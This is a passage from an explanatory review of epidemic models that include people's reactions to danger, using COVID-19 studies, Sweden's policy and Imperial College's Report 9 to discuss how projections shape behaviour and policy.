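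For the general condition, let c be the gain from caution when others are cautious and u the gain when others are careless. If both are positive at high danger, the waves grow at first when

c(danger)/u(danger) > c(safety)/u(safety)

With growing waves, the left side is 1.5/0.5 = 3 and the right side is (−0.5)/(−0.25) = 2. With shrinking waves, the left side is only 0.2.

Hong and colleagues then estimated the payoffs from hospital data for four US states in the first year of the pandemic. With 90 days of data, Texas and Arizona appeared to have growing waves and California a single peak. With 120 or 150 days, all three appeared to have shrinking waves. Colorado had shrinking waves throughout, but there the model's assumed seasonal change in transmission was enough to produce a second wave even if people did not react.

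These labels are therefore fragile, and the estimated payoffs behind them can be badly wrong even when the curve fits. In tests on simulated single-peak epidemics, the method matched the infections closely, but its errors in the four payoff differences typically totalled more than 3, when the true differences totalled between 4 and 5. The model is more useful for showing how incentives could make waves grow than for measuring Texans' incentives.

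### What a model gets wrong without feedback

In *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026) tested how much leaving out people's reaction to danger matters. They fitted four versions of an SEIR model with an added group for deaths. One kept β constant, and the other three multiplied β0 by a factor that falls as daily deaths rise, with no delay. If z is daily deaths times the strength of the reaction, the three factors are as follows.

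| | Exponential: e^(−z) | Rational: 1/(1 + z) | Mixed: e^(−z)/(1 + z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission left at z = 0.5 | 61% | 67% | 40% |
| Transmission left at z = 1 | 37% | 50% | 18% |
| Transmission left at z = 2 | 14% | 33% | 5% |
| z at which growth stops, for an R0 of 2.4 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 0.48 |

The rational form is the formula from the worked example. The mixed form multiplies the other two, so it cuts transmission the most at any given number of deaths.

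Pant and colleagues used daily COVID-19 deaths from 1 March to 1 July 2020 in 19 US states and Washington, DC. They left out places with too few deaths and places where deaths had not clearly risen and fallen by July. The second rule excluded states where deaths levelled off after the peak, so the sample lacks some of the places where feedback should be easiest to see. For each location and model, they simulated many combinations of R0, initial infections, death rate and strength of reaction, and kept those that best matched the recorded deaths.

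All three models with feedback had a lower median error than the constant model in at least 18 of the 20 places. In Indiana, the mixed form cut the error by 90%. In the constant model, deaths fell too fast after the peak, whereas the recorded deaths rose sharply and declined slowly.

Pant and colleagues acknowledge that an extra adjustable parameter usually improves a fit, so they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models explain the data and penalise unnecessary parameters. These favoured the mixed form in the same 18 places, by odds ranging from less than 4 to 1 in New Jersey to more than 11,000 to 1 in Washington, DC.

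The constant model also gave a lower R0 than the mixed form in all 20 places, with a median gap of 1.26 and a range of 0.15 to 2.67. Yet it gave a larger final epidemic size in every place, by a median of 2.96 percentage points and by as much as 7.87 points in Wisconsin, even though a lower R0 would usually mean fewer infections.

R0 is low because a constant β has to fit both the fast rise and the slow decline, which makes it too low for the opening weeks, before people reacted. A model with feedback can start with a high β0 and let transmission fall as deaths mount.

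Final size depends on the overshoot as well as on R0. Suppose the constant model gives an R0 of 2.4, so 88% of people eventually catch the virus. Adding the median gap gives the feedback model an R0 of 3.66. Its herd immunity threshold is 73%, and if nobody reacted, 97% would catch the virus. Caution slows the spread, so fewer people are infectious when the population reaches the threshold, and the overshoot is smaller. The total can be anywhere between 73% and 97%. A total of 85%, for example, would be 3 points below the constant model's despite the higher R0.

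In these models, the epidemic's final size cannot go below 73% of the population. Caution disappears as deaths approach zero, so the epidemic would start again if more people were still susceptible. Nobody can check either model's final size against reality, because vaccines and new variants arrived before the first strain's epidemic could end.

Pant and colleagues tested whether leaving out feedback is enough to cause both errors. They generated artificial death curves from the models with feedback, using parameter values fitted to Massachusetts, and added a little noise. When they fitted the constant model to these curves, it underestimated R0 and overestimated the final size, and both errors grew with the strength of the reaction. The model that had generated the data recovered the true values. The errors can therefore arise without bad data, but the test cannot show that real people reacted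 as the formula assumes.

They also proved a theorem about final size. If two models have the same R0, and one of them lets transmission fall below β0 but never rise above it, that model's final size A is no larger than the constant model's. The proof starts from the equation for susceptible people, dS/dt = −β·S·I/N. Dividing by S and adding up over the whole epidemic gives the logarithm of the share who escape infection. Since β is never above β0, that share is at least exp(−R0·A), which means that

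A ≤ 1 − exp(−R0·A)

Replacing the inequality sign with an equals sign gives the final-size equation for a constant β. When R0 is 2.4, the inequality holds only for A up to 88%. For example, the right-hand side is 70% when A is 50%, but only 90% when A is 95%.

The theorem compares models with the same R0, but the fitted models had different R0s. It therefore does not prove that the constant model must overestimate final size when fitted to data, although Pant and colleagues call the double error an inevitable mathematical consequence. In the example, an R0 of 3.66 would allow a final size of up to 97%, well above the constant model's 88%. The fitted totals were lower in all 20 places, but this is an empirical result.

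The data from New York and Iowa favoured the constant model over the mixed form, Iowa's by only 2 to 1 but New York's by about 50 to 1. New York had one of the worst early outbreaks, and its people changed their behaviour a great deal, yet deaths there fell almost as fast as they had risen. Pant and colleagues suggest that a steep decline may mean either a weak reaction or one so fast that it quickly suppressed the virus. Slow relaxation could also produce a steep decline, because deaths keep falling if people continue to stay at home, but these models assume that people relax as soon as deaths fall. A death curve alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly people reacted.

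The choice of feedback model is also uncertain. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (2025) tested three models on the first wave in nine places and found that the best one depended on the place and the data available.

Early in an epidemic, the data contain almost no information about how people react to danger. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated 100 artificial epidemics with SEIRb and tried to recover the parameters they had used. With 60 days of deaths, they estimated the initial transmission rate well, but they needed data covering the first wave to estimate the strength and delay of the reaction. At 60 days, a model without feedback estimated the initial transmission rate even better because it had fewer parameters to fit. Its estimates became worse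 as more data came in, and it could not produce later waves. So the low R0 that Pant and colleagues found is an error that comes from fitting a whole wave. In the first weeks, a modeller can leave out the reaction and still get a good fit, with no sign that the model will fail later.

### Why death tolls differed so much

By 2022, COVID-19 had killed about 10 people per million in New Zealand and more than 2,000 per million in the UK and the US. Yet governments had adopted broadly similar measures, and over periods of months, stricter policies were associated with little or no difference in deaths. Some researchers concluded that the measures did not work.

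Rahmandad and colleagues argue that models without feedback create this puzzle. In the balance formula, every country with an R0 of 2.4 has to cut transmission by 58% to stop growth. The value of α determines how many deaths it takes to bring about that cut. Two countries can therefore end up with equally strict measures and very different death tolls. Comparing strictness with deaths would then show no relationship, even though the measures hold Rt at 1.

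Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, estimated α for 136 countries with a version of SEIRb. In the median country, 0.09 daily deaths per million were enough to halve transmission, and the 90% range across countries was 0.003 to 2.67. With an R0 of 2.4, growth would stop at 0.13 daily deaths per million in the median country, 0.004 at the low end of the range and 3.7 at the high end, an almost 900-fold difference between the two ends.

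They estimated each country's responsiveness, α, from data up to March 2021 and compared it with deaths over the next six months. Across 119 countries, the correlation was −0.625 on logarithmic scales, so more responsive countries tended to have fewer deaths. In a smaller set of 46 countries, those one standard deviation more responsive had about a third as many deaths. National income, hospital beds and the strictness of policy predicted little. Together with responsiveness, they explained only 28% of the variation.

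This test is less independent than it looks. If Rt is near 1, α is roughly (R0 − 1)/f, so a country with few deaths gets a high α almost automatically. Using α to predict later deaths is therefore close to using earlier deaths to predict later ones. The correlation shows that differences between countries lasted, which geography or border controls could also explain. The formula fits New Zealand especially badly because the country eliminated the virus for long periods, rather than holding Rt at 1 with a steady, low number of deaths.

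Age is a better test because the balance formula contains no fatality rate. If only reactions to deaths mattered, an older population would react sooner and have fewer infections, but not more deaths. *Global ecological analysis of COVID-19 mortality* found that countries with a higher median age had more deaths per million in 2020, as did those with more obesity. Countries that had experienced the 2002–2003 SARS outbreak had fewer deaths, which could itself reflect responsiveness. Lim and colleagues also found a link between age and deaths in the period they used to estimate α, but it had disappeared by April to September 2021. The feedback account therefore fits the later period better, as expected if countries take time to reach their balance point.

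The missing fatality rate also complicates the choice of whom to vaccinate first. Most modelling studies recommended starting with older people, who are the most likely to die. But if people relax whenever deaths fall, vaccinating the old lets infections climb until deaths are back near the old level. Vaccinating people with many contacts lowers the reproduction number. In the worked example, cutting that number from 2.4 to 2.0 lowers the balance point from 2.8 deaths per million per day to 2.0. Rahmandad and colleagues cite a study in which adding feedback to a well-known US model changed the recommended first group from the elderly to people with many contacts. This reversal depends on people responding to the national death count. People who respond to case numbers or their own risk may not relax when deaths among the old decline.

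Rahmandad and Lim, in *Risk-driven responses to COVID-19 eliminate the tradeoff between lives and livelihoods*, use a model of 118 countries to argue that there was largely no trade-off between saving lives and protecting the economy. After an early outbreak and a first reaction, each country in the model enters a long period in which Rt stays near 1. Every country then has to keep contacts low enough to hold Rt there, so a country that waits for more deaths before acting gains little economically.

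The formula supports this for most countries but not for the least responsive ones, where so many people catch the virus that immunity begins to replace caution. In the country where it takes 2.67 daily deaths per million to halve transmission, about 22% of people would catch the virus in a year at the balance point, assuming a fatality rate of 0.5%. Transmission per infectious contact could return to 53% of normal, but about 1,100 people per million would die that year. In the median country, fewer than 1% would catch the virus and about 45 per million would die, though people would still have to hold transmission at about 42% of normal.

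## How much people changed before they were ordered to

In the formula β0/(1 + α·f), the single parameter α covers both voluntary caution, such as a family cancelling a dinner, and government orders, such as a governor closing restaurants. That may be good enough for forecasting deaths while policy stays the same. But to project what happens when a government lifts an order, a modeller has to know how much of people's caution will end when the order does.

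Voluntary changes in behaviour are hard to separate from the effects of government orders because governments tend to issue orders when cases are rising, which is also when people become frightened. Contacts would have fallen somewhat without the orders. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, a review of evidence from four countries, lists this among the main obstacles, along with the impossibility of randomly assigning people to most measures. The next best method is to compare places where people were about equally afraid but lived under different rules.

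### Shops on two sides of a border

The Quad Cities lie on both banks of the Mississippi River. In spring 2020, Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, across the river in Iowa, never had one. All four belong to one commuting zone, an area within which most people live and work, so their residents presumably faced similar danger and heard similar news.

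Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million businesses across the United States between 1 March and 16 May 2020. They recorded orders by county, because many counties acted before their states did. They then compared businesses in the same commuting zone in the same week where one jurisdiction never had an order or acted later than its neighbour. Illinois, for example, issued its order on 20 March, while Wisconsin waited until the following week.

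Visits to businesses fell by 60% between the start of March and mid-April. Among businesses in the same zone, those under an order had about 7% fewer visits than those without one. This difference was almost the same whether the neighbouring area acted later or not at all. When businesses are compared without regard to zone, those under an order had about half as many visits, which makes orders seem to explain most of the fall. Visits fell by about 8% when orders began and rose by about 5% when places repealed them.

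Goolsbee and Syverson attribute 7 percentage points of the 60-point fall in visits to orders. The share due to orders is smaller, because their 7% is a proportion of the visits that would have remained without an order. If 40 of every 100 visits remained under an order, about 43 would have remained without one, so the order prevented only about 3.

Other patterns in the data also suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits fell further in counties with more deaths. The busiest fifth of businesses lost over 70% of their visits at the low point, while the quietest fifth lost about 45%. Orders against particular businesses had large effects, but much of this was customers moving elsewhere. Restaurant closures sharply reduced visits to bars and restaurants, while visits to food shops rose by a similar proportion.

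However, not all of the remaining nine tenths of the fall was private choice. The comparison counts as voluntary any change caused by things both sides of a border shared, including school closures and federal advice. The Illinois order may also have alarmed people in Iowa, which would hide part of its effect. Shop visits are also only a rough guide to infections, many of which happen at home, at school or at work.

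Lockdowns can still be useful even if they have only a small effect on visits. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Syverson argues that people take precautions only until the nuisance equals the benefit to themselves. They leave out much of the harm they do by infecting others, so there is a case for restricting contact beyond what people choose. Small reductions in transmission can also add up. If an order lowers Rt from 1 to 0.93, infections halve in ten rounds of transmission, or about two months, provided nobody relaxes as infections fall.

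### Lockdowns in 11 European countries

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), mostly at Imperial College London, reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They inferred past infections from the deaths recorded in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, then used those infections to estimate Rt. They estimated that lockdown cut Rt by 81% and that all the measures together had prevented 3.1 million deaths.

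The model gives each country its own starting reproduction number (Rt), 3.8 on average. Rt changes only when the government introduces a measure, such as closing schools or banning public events, and it drops immediately. Each measure has the same proportional effect in every country, except the last one introduced, whose effect can vary between countries. If people become more careful on their own, the model can attribute the resulting change in Rt only to a government measure.

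Flaxman and colleagues stated this assumption and acknowledged that 3.1 million is too high in one respect, because people would have changed their behaviour even without government action. The number is a worst case, like the 510,000 deaths in Report 9. At a fatality rate of about 1%, it implies about 310 million infections by early May, in countries with about 375 million people. The 81% is more important for forecasting, because they presented it as an estimate of lockdown's actual effect.

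Sweden had no lockdown, yet its deaths also declined. According to Lund University's *Three reasons why mathematical models failed to predict the spread*, this made Kristian Soltesz and his colleagues suspicious of a model that attributed the fall in transmission to lockdown in ten other countries but to a ban on public events in Sweden. When they reran the published code, the model estimated that the ban cut Rt by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

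The ban was the last measure on Sweden's list. Its date depended on whether the modeller counted the limit of 500 people, from 12 March, or the limit of 50, from 29 March. When Soltesz's group made a different Swedish measure the last one, most of the fall in Rt was attributed to that measure instead. The 11 countries introduced their measures within four weeks, and the time from infection to death varies by weeks between patients. A death curve therefore gives little information about which of several measures introduced a few days apart lowered Rt.

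*Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2020) fitted a second Imperial model to the same deaths. In this model, Rt varies with Google's data on how often people went to places such as shops, stations and workplaces.

| Country | Rt the day before lockdown, step model | Rt once lockdown began, step model | Rt once lockdown began, mobility model |
|---|---|---|---|
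| UK | 3.39 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Italy | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Norway | 2.42 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Spain | 4.29 | 0.67 | 1.78 |
| Belgium | 4.30 | 0.90 | 4.83 |

The two models produce similar death curves from very different histories of Rt. In the step model, British transmission was at full strength until lockdown, whereas in the mobility model Rt had already fallen most of the way to 1 by then. The mobility model fitted better on criteria that penalise extra parameters. The step model's estimate of lockdown's effect was also unstable, falling from 80% to 73% when Chin and colleagues added Greece, the Netherlands and Portugal, and to 64% when they extended the data to July.

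Chin and colleagues conclude that the claimed benefits of lockdown "appear grossly exaggerated". Their results support the weaker conclusion that we cannot tell from these data how large the benefits were. Movement falls both when people are afraid and when governments restrict it, so the mobility model does not separate the effects of fear and restrictions. Even in that model, Rt was well above 1 in Belgium, France and Spain when lockdown began. A third model, which included both mobility and government measures, showed no clear effect of lockdown when fitted to data up to May, but a clear effect when fitted to data up to July.

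In a commentary on Flaxman and colleagues' paper, Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) object that Rt falls as people become immune and as they change their behaviour voluntarily. The point about voluntary change is the serious one, because immunity can't have mattered much. Flaxman and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of the population had caught the virus by 4 May, which would lower Rt by about 4%.

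In *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2021) tried to estimate when infections peaked while assuming as little as possible. He let the number of fatal infections follow any smooth curve and found the curve that best matched the deaths. In the UK, fatal infections appeared to be falling before full lockdown began on 24 March. The Imperial model produced the same result once Wood allowed Rt to change smoothly instead of in steps.

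Smoothing can shift the estimated peak. Wood simulated an epidemic that doubled every three days until lockdown and then dropped at once by 80%, and his method placed the peak two or three days before lockdown instead of one day before. He also stressed that Rt fell further after lockdown, so the analysis does not rule out an effect from lockdown. A decline before lockdown was not necessarily voluntary, since the British government had already closed schools and pubs.

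Flaxman's reply appears in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. By January 2021, he said, there had been so many second and third lockdowns that their effects were visible "with the naked eye", and he gave Ireland as an example. But a curve that turns down after a lockdown doesn't show what would have happened without one. When Wood extended his analysis to England's next two lockdowns, infections again seemed to have started falling beforehand.

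Estimates of a measure's effect depend on the method, even when the data are the same. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied several methods to 500 US counties from March to August 2020. A descendant of the Imperial model estimated that closing schools cut Rt by 67%. Another method compared counties that had a measure with counties that did not, while removing changes common to all counties on a given day. It found no significant effect from closing schools, and estimated that stay-at-home orders cut Rt by 7% or 17%, depending on the version of the method.

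Government measures alone explained 22% of the variation in how much time people spent at home, and adding those common daily changes raised this to 66%. The result for schools is weak evidence because American schools closed almost everywhere within a few days, leaving few open ones for comparison.

Orders may matter most for schools. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* (Stokes, Turner and colleagues, 2022) compared 130 countries by the measures they had in place before their first death, when governments could not yet be reacting to deaths at home. Earlier and stricter school closures were associated with 1.23 fewer daily deaths per million, and workplace closures with 0.26 fewer. Stay-at-home orders had no clear association with deaths. One explanation is that frightened people can skip a restaurant meal without being told to, whereas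 most pupils and employees have to turn up while the building is open. Countries that closed schools early may also have differed in other ways that the study could not adjust for.

### Sweden

Sweden is a test of what happens when a government issues few orders. In spring 2020 it kept schools for younger children and restaurants open, asked people to work from home if they could, and advised those over 70 to avoid contact. It did limit gatherings by law, and older pupils and university students moved to online teaching.

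Wood cites an estimate of around 40,000 deaths for a policy of mitigation like Sweden's. Another model, adapted from the Imperial program, projected at least 96,000 deaths by 1 July. FEE, an American free-market think tank, judged Sweden's policy against that number, although the sentence it quotes includes the condition "without mitigation". The same model was more clearly wrong about hospital care. It projected that, under Sweden's actual strategy, the need for intensive-care beds would reach at least 40 times the pre-pandemic capacity of 526, but the actual peak was close to 526.

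*COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden in response to non-pharmaceutical mitigation* (Sjödin, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) sets out five scenarios, with changes in behaviour starting on 20 March.

| Distancing, ages 0–59 | Distancing, ages 60 and over | Isolation of infectious people | Peak intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No change | Over 10,000 |
| Modest | Moderate | No change | About 9,000 |
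| Modest | Moderately strong | No change | About 7,000 |
| Moderate | Strong to very strong | Increased | Just over 500 |
| Moderate | Strong | Increased further | Under 300 |

Projected deaths in Sweden by 1 September ranged from 5,000 to 41,000. The country had recorded 5,646 by 21 July, according to Medical Xpress's *Another 3,000 COVID-19 deaths likely in Sweden* (2020). The fourth scenario, with moderate distancing among younger people, matched deaths and hospital use up to the end of May.

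The need for intensive care beds falls from 7,000 to about 500 between the third and fourth scenarios. Younger people go from "modest" to "moderate" distancing, older people take more care, and more infectious people stay at home. Together these changes stop the epidemic from growing. A modeller who slightly underestimated how careful Swedes would be could therefore overestimate the need for intensive care more than tenfold.

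*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic*, a comparative review, is too harsh in calling this model's predictions "way off the mark". The early version it discusses gave about 40,000 deaths with distancing alone, but 5,000 to 8,000 with stricter isolation, and the second range was about right for the first wave. It was hard to know in advance that Swedes would behave like the people in the stricter scenarios, mostly on advice rather than orders. Sjödin and colleagues chose the best scenario after seeing the data, and they inferred the amount of distancing from the epidemic instead of measuring it.

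Voluntary caution was enough to avoid the worst case but did not bring deaths as low as in neighbouring countries. In *The effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the demand for health care*, intensive-care use and deaths at first followed the same trend in Sweden, Denmark and Norway. Both began to fall in Denmark and Norway relative to Sweden two to three weeks after those countries locked down, about the delay expected if lockdown had reduced infections. *Lack of COVID-19 Lockdown Increased Deaths in Sweden, Analysis Concludes* (Barney, 2020) reports an analysis in which Sweden did about as well as France, Italy and Spain, and better than its official measures alone would predict.

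Swedish officials draw a more favourable conclusion in *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden* (Tegnell, Bessö and colleagues, 2023), which holds that recommendations achieved about as much as strict laws did in comparable countries. They are judging their own work, and the answer depends on whether Sweden is compared with Norway or with Spain. Swedes kept their distance too, though others have taken Sweden as proof that distancing barely mattered. Chalmers and Lonergan (2020), in *A cuckoo COVID coincidence?*, call that conclusion "a large logical leap".

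### Whether people keep reacting the same way

For forecasting, it may not matter whether people act from fear or under orders, if they react to the same danger in the same way next time. There is good evidence that people do react to danger. Lewis, Pablo and colleagues looked for signs of behavioural feedback in 708 places (96 countries, 50 US states and 562 US counties) in *Evidence for Behavioral Autorepression in Covid-19 Epidemiological Dynamics* (2024).

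The study looked for three signs of feedback between deaths and behaviour: a counterintuitive correlation between movement and deaths, which can arise because high deaths keep people at home; the size of random fluctuations, which feedback tends to dampen; and the pattern of successive waves. It found all three, estimated the average strength of the feedback, and reported that its models had to include feedback to forecast deaths accurately. However, governments also respond to deaths, so these signs do not separate private caution from government action. The study also covers only the early epidemic, and the average strength it estimated may not hold later.

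In December 2020, the economists Andrew Atkeson, Karen Kopecky and Tao Zha found that a simple model with behavioural feedback fitted the growth of daily deaths well across many countries and US states. But when they estimated the strength of people's reaction from the early phase and then held it fixed, they needed large extra shifts in transmission to match what came later. Each shift, which they called a wedge, is the factor by which transmission differs from what the model predicts at a given level of disease.

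The worked example from the previous section shows how large a wedge can get. If the first wave gives an R0 of 2.4 and an α of 0.5, and deaths later hold steady at 8 per million per day, the formula gives an Rt of 2.4/(1 + 0.5 × 8), or 0.48, so infections should be halving every six days or so. To match the steady deaths, the modeller has to multiply transmission by a wedge of about 2.1. The model then fits perfectly, but only because the modeller already knows the deaths, whereas a forecaster would have to predict the wedge.

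One possible cause is pandemic fatigue, in which people take fewer precautions over time even though the danger is the same. If fatigue halves α from 0.5 to 0.25, the death rate at which growth stops doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 per million per day. If masks also reduce the chance of infection per contact by 20%, that rate falls back to about 3.7. Deaths show only the net result, which a new variant or a change of season could also produce.

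Direct evidence on fatigue is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' county data, bans on small gatherings worked at first and then lost some of their effect, but stay-at-home orders became more effective over three weeks. *COVID-19 Modeling Outcome versus Reality in Sweden* (Carlsson and Söderberg-Nauclér, 2022) covers the period from autumn 2020 to spring 2021, when Sweden's official measures changed little. Standard models greatly overestimated the spread unless they assumed that contacts kept falling throughout, whereas fatigue would have led them to underestimate it. Perhaps Swedes became steadily more careful, or perhaps the models left out something else that slowed the virus.

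Robert Lucas described this problem in economics in 1976. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, was that a relation estimated under one policy can change under another, because people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do. The standard example is that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. If a government tries to exploit this by raising inflation, workers and firms come to expect higher prices and set wages accordingly, and the extra inflation stops creating jobs.

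The strength of people's reaction to deaths, α, is the same kind of relation. An α estimated in spring 2020 reflects what people did while governments were telling them to stay at home and often paying them to do so. If a government then reopens restaurants, people may take it as a sign that eating out is safe, so the policy the modeller is trying to assess may itself lower α. The small rise in visits after American repeals suggests that this effect was weak at first, but Goolsbee and Syverson's data end on 16 May, soon after the first repeals. News of a vaccine could raise α, since a few more months of caution would then be enough to avoid catching the virus before being vaccinated.

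Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and expect, and derive their behaviour from that. The payoffs in Hong and colleagues' model are a step in this direction, though their method often estimated them badly.

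## How a published projection changes what it projects

People who watch the death count would react to an epidemic even if every modeller kept the forecasts in a drawer. A published forecast can add another reaction, to deaths that have not happened yet. The response function can include both:

β = β0/(1 + α·f + κ·p)

Here f is again recent daily deaths per million people, p is the daily death rate that a published forecast gives for the coming weeks, and κ sets how strongly people and governments react to that forecast. A forecaster who knows α can work out how people will behave, but publishing the answer changes their behaviour unless κ is zero.

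Researchers can rarely estimate α separately from κ, because forecasters fit their models to recent deaths and f and p therefore tend to rise together. When people then reduce their contacts, they may be responding to hospital reports, to a projection published at the same time, or to both. Van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and describe three routes by which Report 9 may have changed the British epidemic: through scientific advisers, through ministers, and directly through the people who read about it. They consider the influence on advisers and ministers well documented, but call the direct influence on individuals "more speculative".

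### Britain's change of course in March 2020

The British government first planned to slow the epidemic without stopping it. On 5 March, according to the minutes of the *Thirteenth meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020), SAGE supported isolating people with symptoms and their households within one to two weeks, and shielding the over-65s and the chronically ill about two weeks after that. Its members expected that stopping transmission would only postpone the epidemic. *SAGE 15 minutes* (2020) records that they were still unanimous about this on 13 March, when they advised that any country suppressing the virus would face a second peak.

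SAGE's modelling group had already warned on 2 March that more than 500,000 people could die, according to Eastern Eye's *Johnson listened to his scientists*. But the planning documents presented such numbers as a "reasonable worst case", which made them easy to discount. Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial team, considered an infection fatality rate of 1% likely, not a worst case. In his witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), he says that officials seemed to think the projections were unlikely to come true. On 10 March, he asked officials from the Prime Minister's office whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like.

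On 13 March, SAGE learned that the data used for modelling were five to seven days old, so the country had more cases than the committee had thought. Ferguson also asked NHS England's representatives that day whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation plans. They said no, which by his account they had never done at a SAGE meeting before. On 14 March, his team prepared slides comparing mitigation with suppression, and he believes that senior ministers saw them on the morning of 15 March.

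On 16 March, SAGE advised more social distancing as soon as possible, and Boris Johnson asked the public to avoid all unnecessary contact. Imperial College released Report 9 at 5 pm that day. Two days later, SAGE recommended closing schools nationally (*SAGE 17 minutes*, 2020), and the government announced the closure the same day. The lockdown followed on 23 March.

### Advisers and ministers

Van Basshuysen and colleagues draw on a working paper by the philosopher Jonathan Birch to show that the model influenced SAGE. SAGE first listed options, then endorsed the goal of mitigation without choosing measures, and on 18 March recommended a single measure, school closure. Two days earlier, it had discussed the Imperial paper, which plotted demand for intensive-care beds on the same graph as the number available. Some members may not have grasped the size of the gap until they saw the graph.

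Birch (2021), in *Science and policy in extremis*, finds the graph an unconvincing explanation. SAGE had written on 26 February that demand for beds would probably overtake supply well before the peak. But as late as 12 March, the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed the public a slide with no gap between demand and supply, so the size of the shortfall was not common knowledge.

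SAGE attributed its change of advice to accumulating data, including data on the NHS's critical-care capacity, in the minutes of its 16 March meeting, *Sixteenth SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (Covid-19)* (2020). The number of beds was alarming only when compared with a projection of how many patients would need them, so the change did depend on modelling. It did not depend much on this one report, because a group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had reached very similar results with a simpler model.

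On 16 March, SAGE also considered a paper by Steven Riley, one of Ferguson's colleagues, who argued for suppression, saying that mitigation would not end the epidemic quickly. He assumed that fear would make people more cautious as hospitals filled up, which would stretch the epidemic to as much as 18 months. He projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, partly because he expected the fatality rate to rise four- or fivefold once hospitals could not cope. Ferguson thought that past epidemics did not support such a long duration. He left spontaneous caution out of Report 9 because nobody had a validated model of it.

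Van Basshuysen and colleagues support the claim that Report 9 influenced ministers by pointing out that the government changed its strategy immediately after the report's release. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ferguson says that the government had "fundamentally" made the decision the day before. He has an interest in saying so, since many people blame him for the lockdown. Even on his account, ministers had probably seen his team's slides before they decided. INGSA's *Prime Minister issues social distancing advisory* (2020) reports that Johnson's announcement followed modelling in which the new measures cut deaths from 260,000 to 20,000, figures close to two of the totals in Report 9.

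Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course on coronavirus* credits the report with changing policy in both countries, but also notes that the researchers had given the White House their projections about a week earlier. Officials in both Washington and London therefore saw the projections before the public did. The model still influenced the epidemic it describes, but it would have done so without publication.

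A few days' difference in when ministers act can greatly affect the number of deaths. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concludes that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July 2020. This number also comes from a model, but a large effect is plausible because infections were doubling every three to five days.

A projection can also make ministers less willing to act on the next one. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that the controversy over Imperial's numbers may have contributed to the government's refusal of the short "circuit-breaker" lockdown that SAGE urged in September 2020. If they are right, the March projections helped prevent the deaths they projected, looked exaggerated as a result, and weakened the case for the circuit-breaker.

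### Readers

Rules on social contact leave people a lot to decide for themselves. Van Basshuysen and colleagues give the example of a German rule that let a household meet one additional person. Someone could obey it by seeing the same friend all winter or a different friend every evening, but the second gives the virus far more ways to spread. People's choice depends on how dangerous they think the virus is, which they judge partly from published projections.

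CovidSim's results are especially sensitive to the parameter for how much distancing reduces contacts in the community. If the projections frighten people into distancing more, publishing them changes the correct value of that parameter.

As evidence, van Basshuysen and colleagues note that people in many places reduced their contacts before governments told them to. Fear of the epidemic would explain this even without forecasts. In Britain, SAGE noted on 13 March that some people were already distancing without instructions, three days before Report 9 was published. By 23 March, polls showed significant changes in behaviour, according to the minutes of the *Eighteenth SAGE meeting on Covid-19* (2020). But by then Johnson had told people to stay away from pubs, the government had announced that schools would close, and intensive-care wards in London were filling.

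Comparing places, as Goolsbee and Syverson did for stay-at-home orders, does not help here, because people in Iowa and Illinois read the same national forecasts. An experiment could separate reactions to a projection from reactions to current case numbers. Researchers could randomly assign people to see current case numbers either alone or with a projection, then ask both groups how many people they met that week. The experiment would still miss part of the effect, because people who see a projection on every front page also know that their neighbours and employers have seen it.

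### Projections that miss and forecasts that defeat themselves

Imperial's Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in Britain if nobody acted to slow the epidemic. When deaths stayed far below that number, critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that if the report helped to persuade ministers to choose suppression, Britain moved to a different scenario in the same report, and the lower death toll does not refute the projection for the first.

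A forecast has to allow for how people will behave, including how they respond to the forecast itself. Suppose a forecaster announces that 500,000 people will die, and the announcement frightens people into staying at home. If 45,000 die, the forecast was still wrong, even though publishing it caused the error.

The defence of projections has a gap, because modellers usually treat the policy as the condition but only assume how people will carry it out. Suppose a team projects 20,000 deaths if pubs and schools close, assuming that people cut their contacts by 75%. The government closes both, but the projection alarms people into cutting contacts by 85%, and 12,000 die. The projection was never tested if the 75% was part of the condition, but if it was part of the model, the projection was wrong, partly because of the alarm it caused. Modellers can avoid this ambiguity by saying in advance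 which it is.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

It may seem that a public forecast of human behaviour can never be right, since people will react to whatever it says. But a forecaster who knows how people react can look for a number that is still correct after they have done so. In an invented example, announcing F deaths leads to

g(F) = 500,000/(1 + F/50,000)

| Deaths announced | Deaths that follow |
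|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 |
| 45,000 | 263,000 |
| 100,000 | 167,000 |
| 135,000 | 135,000 |
| 250,000 | 83,000 |
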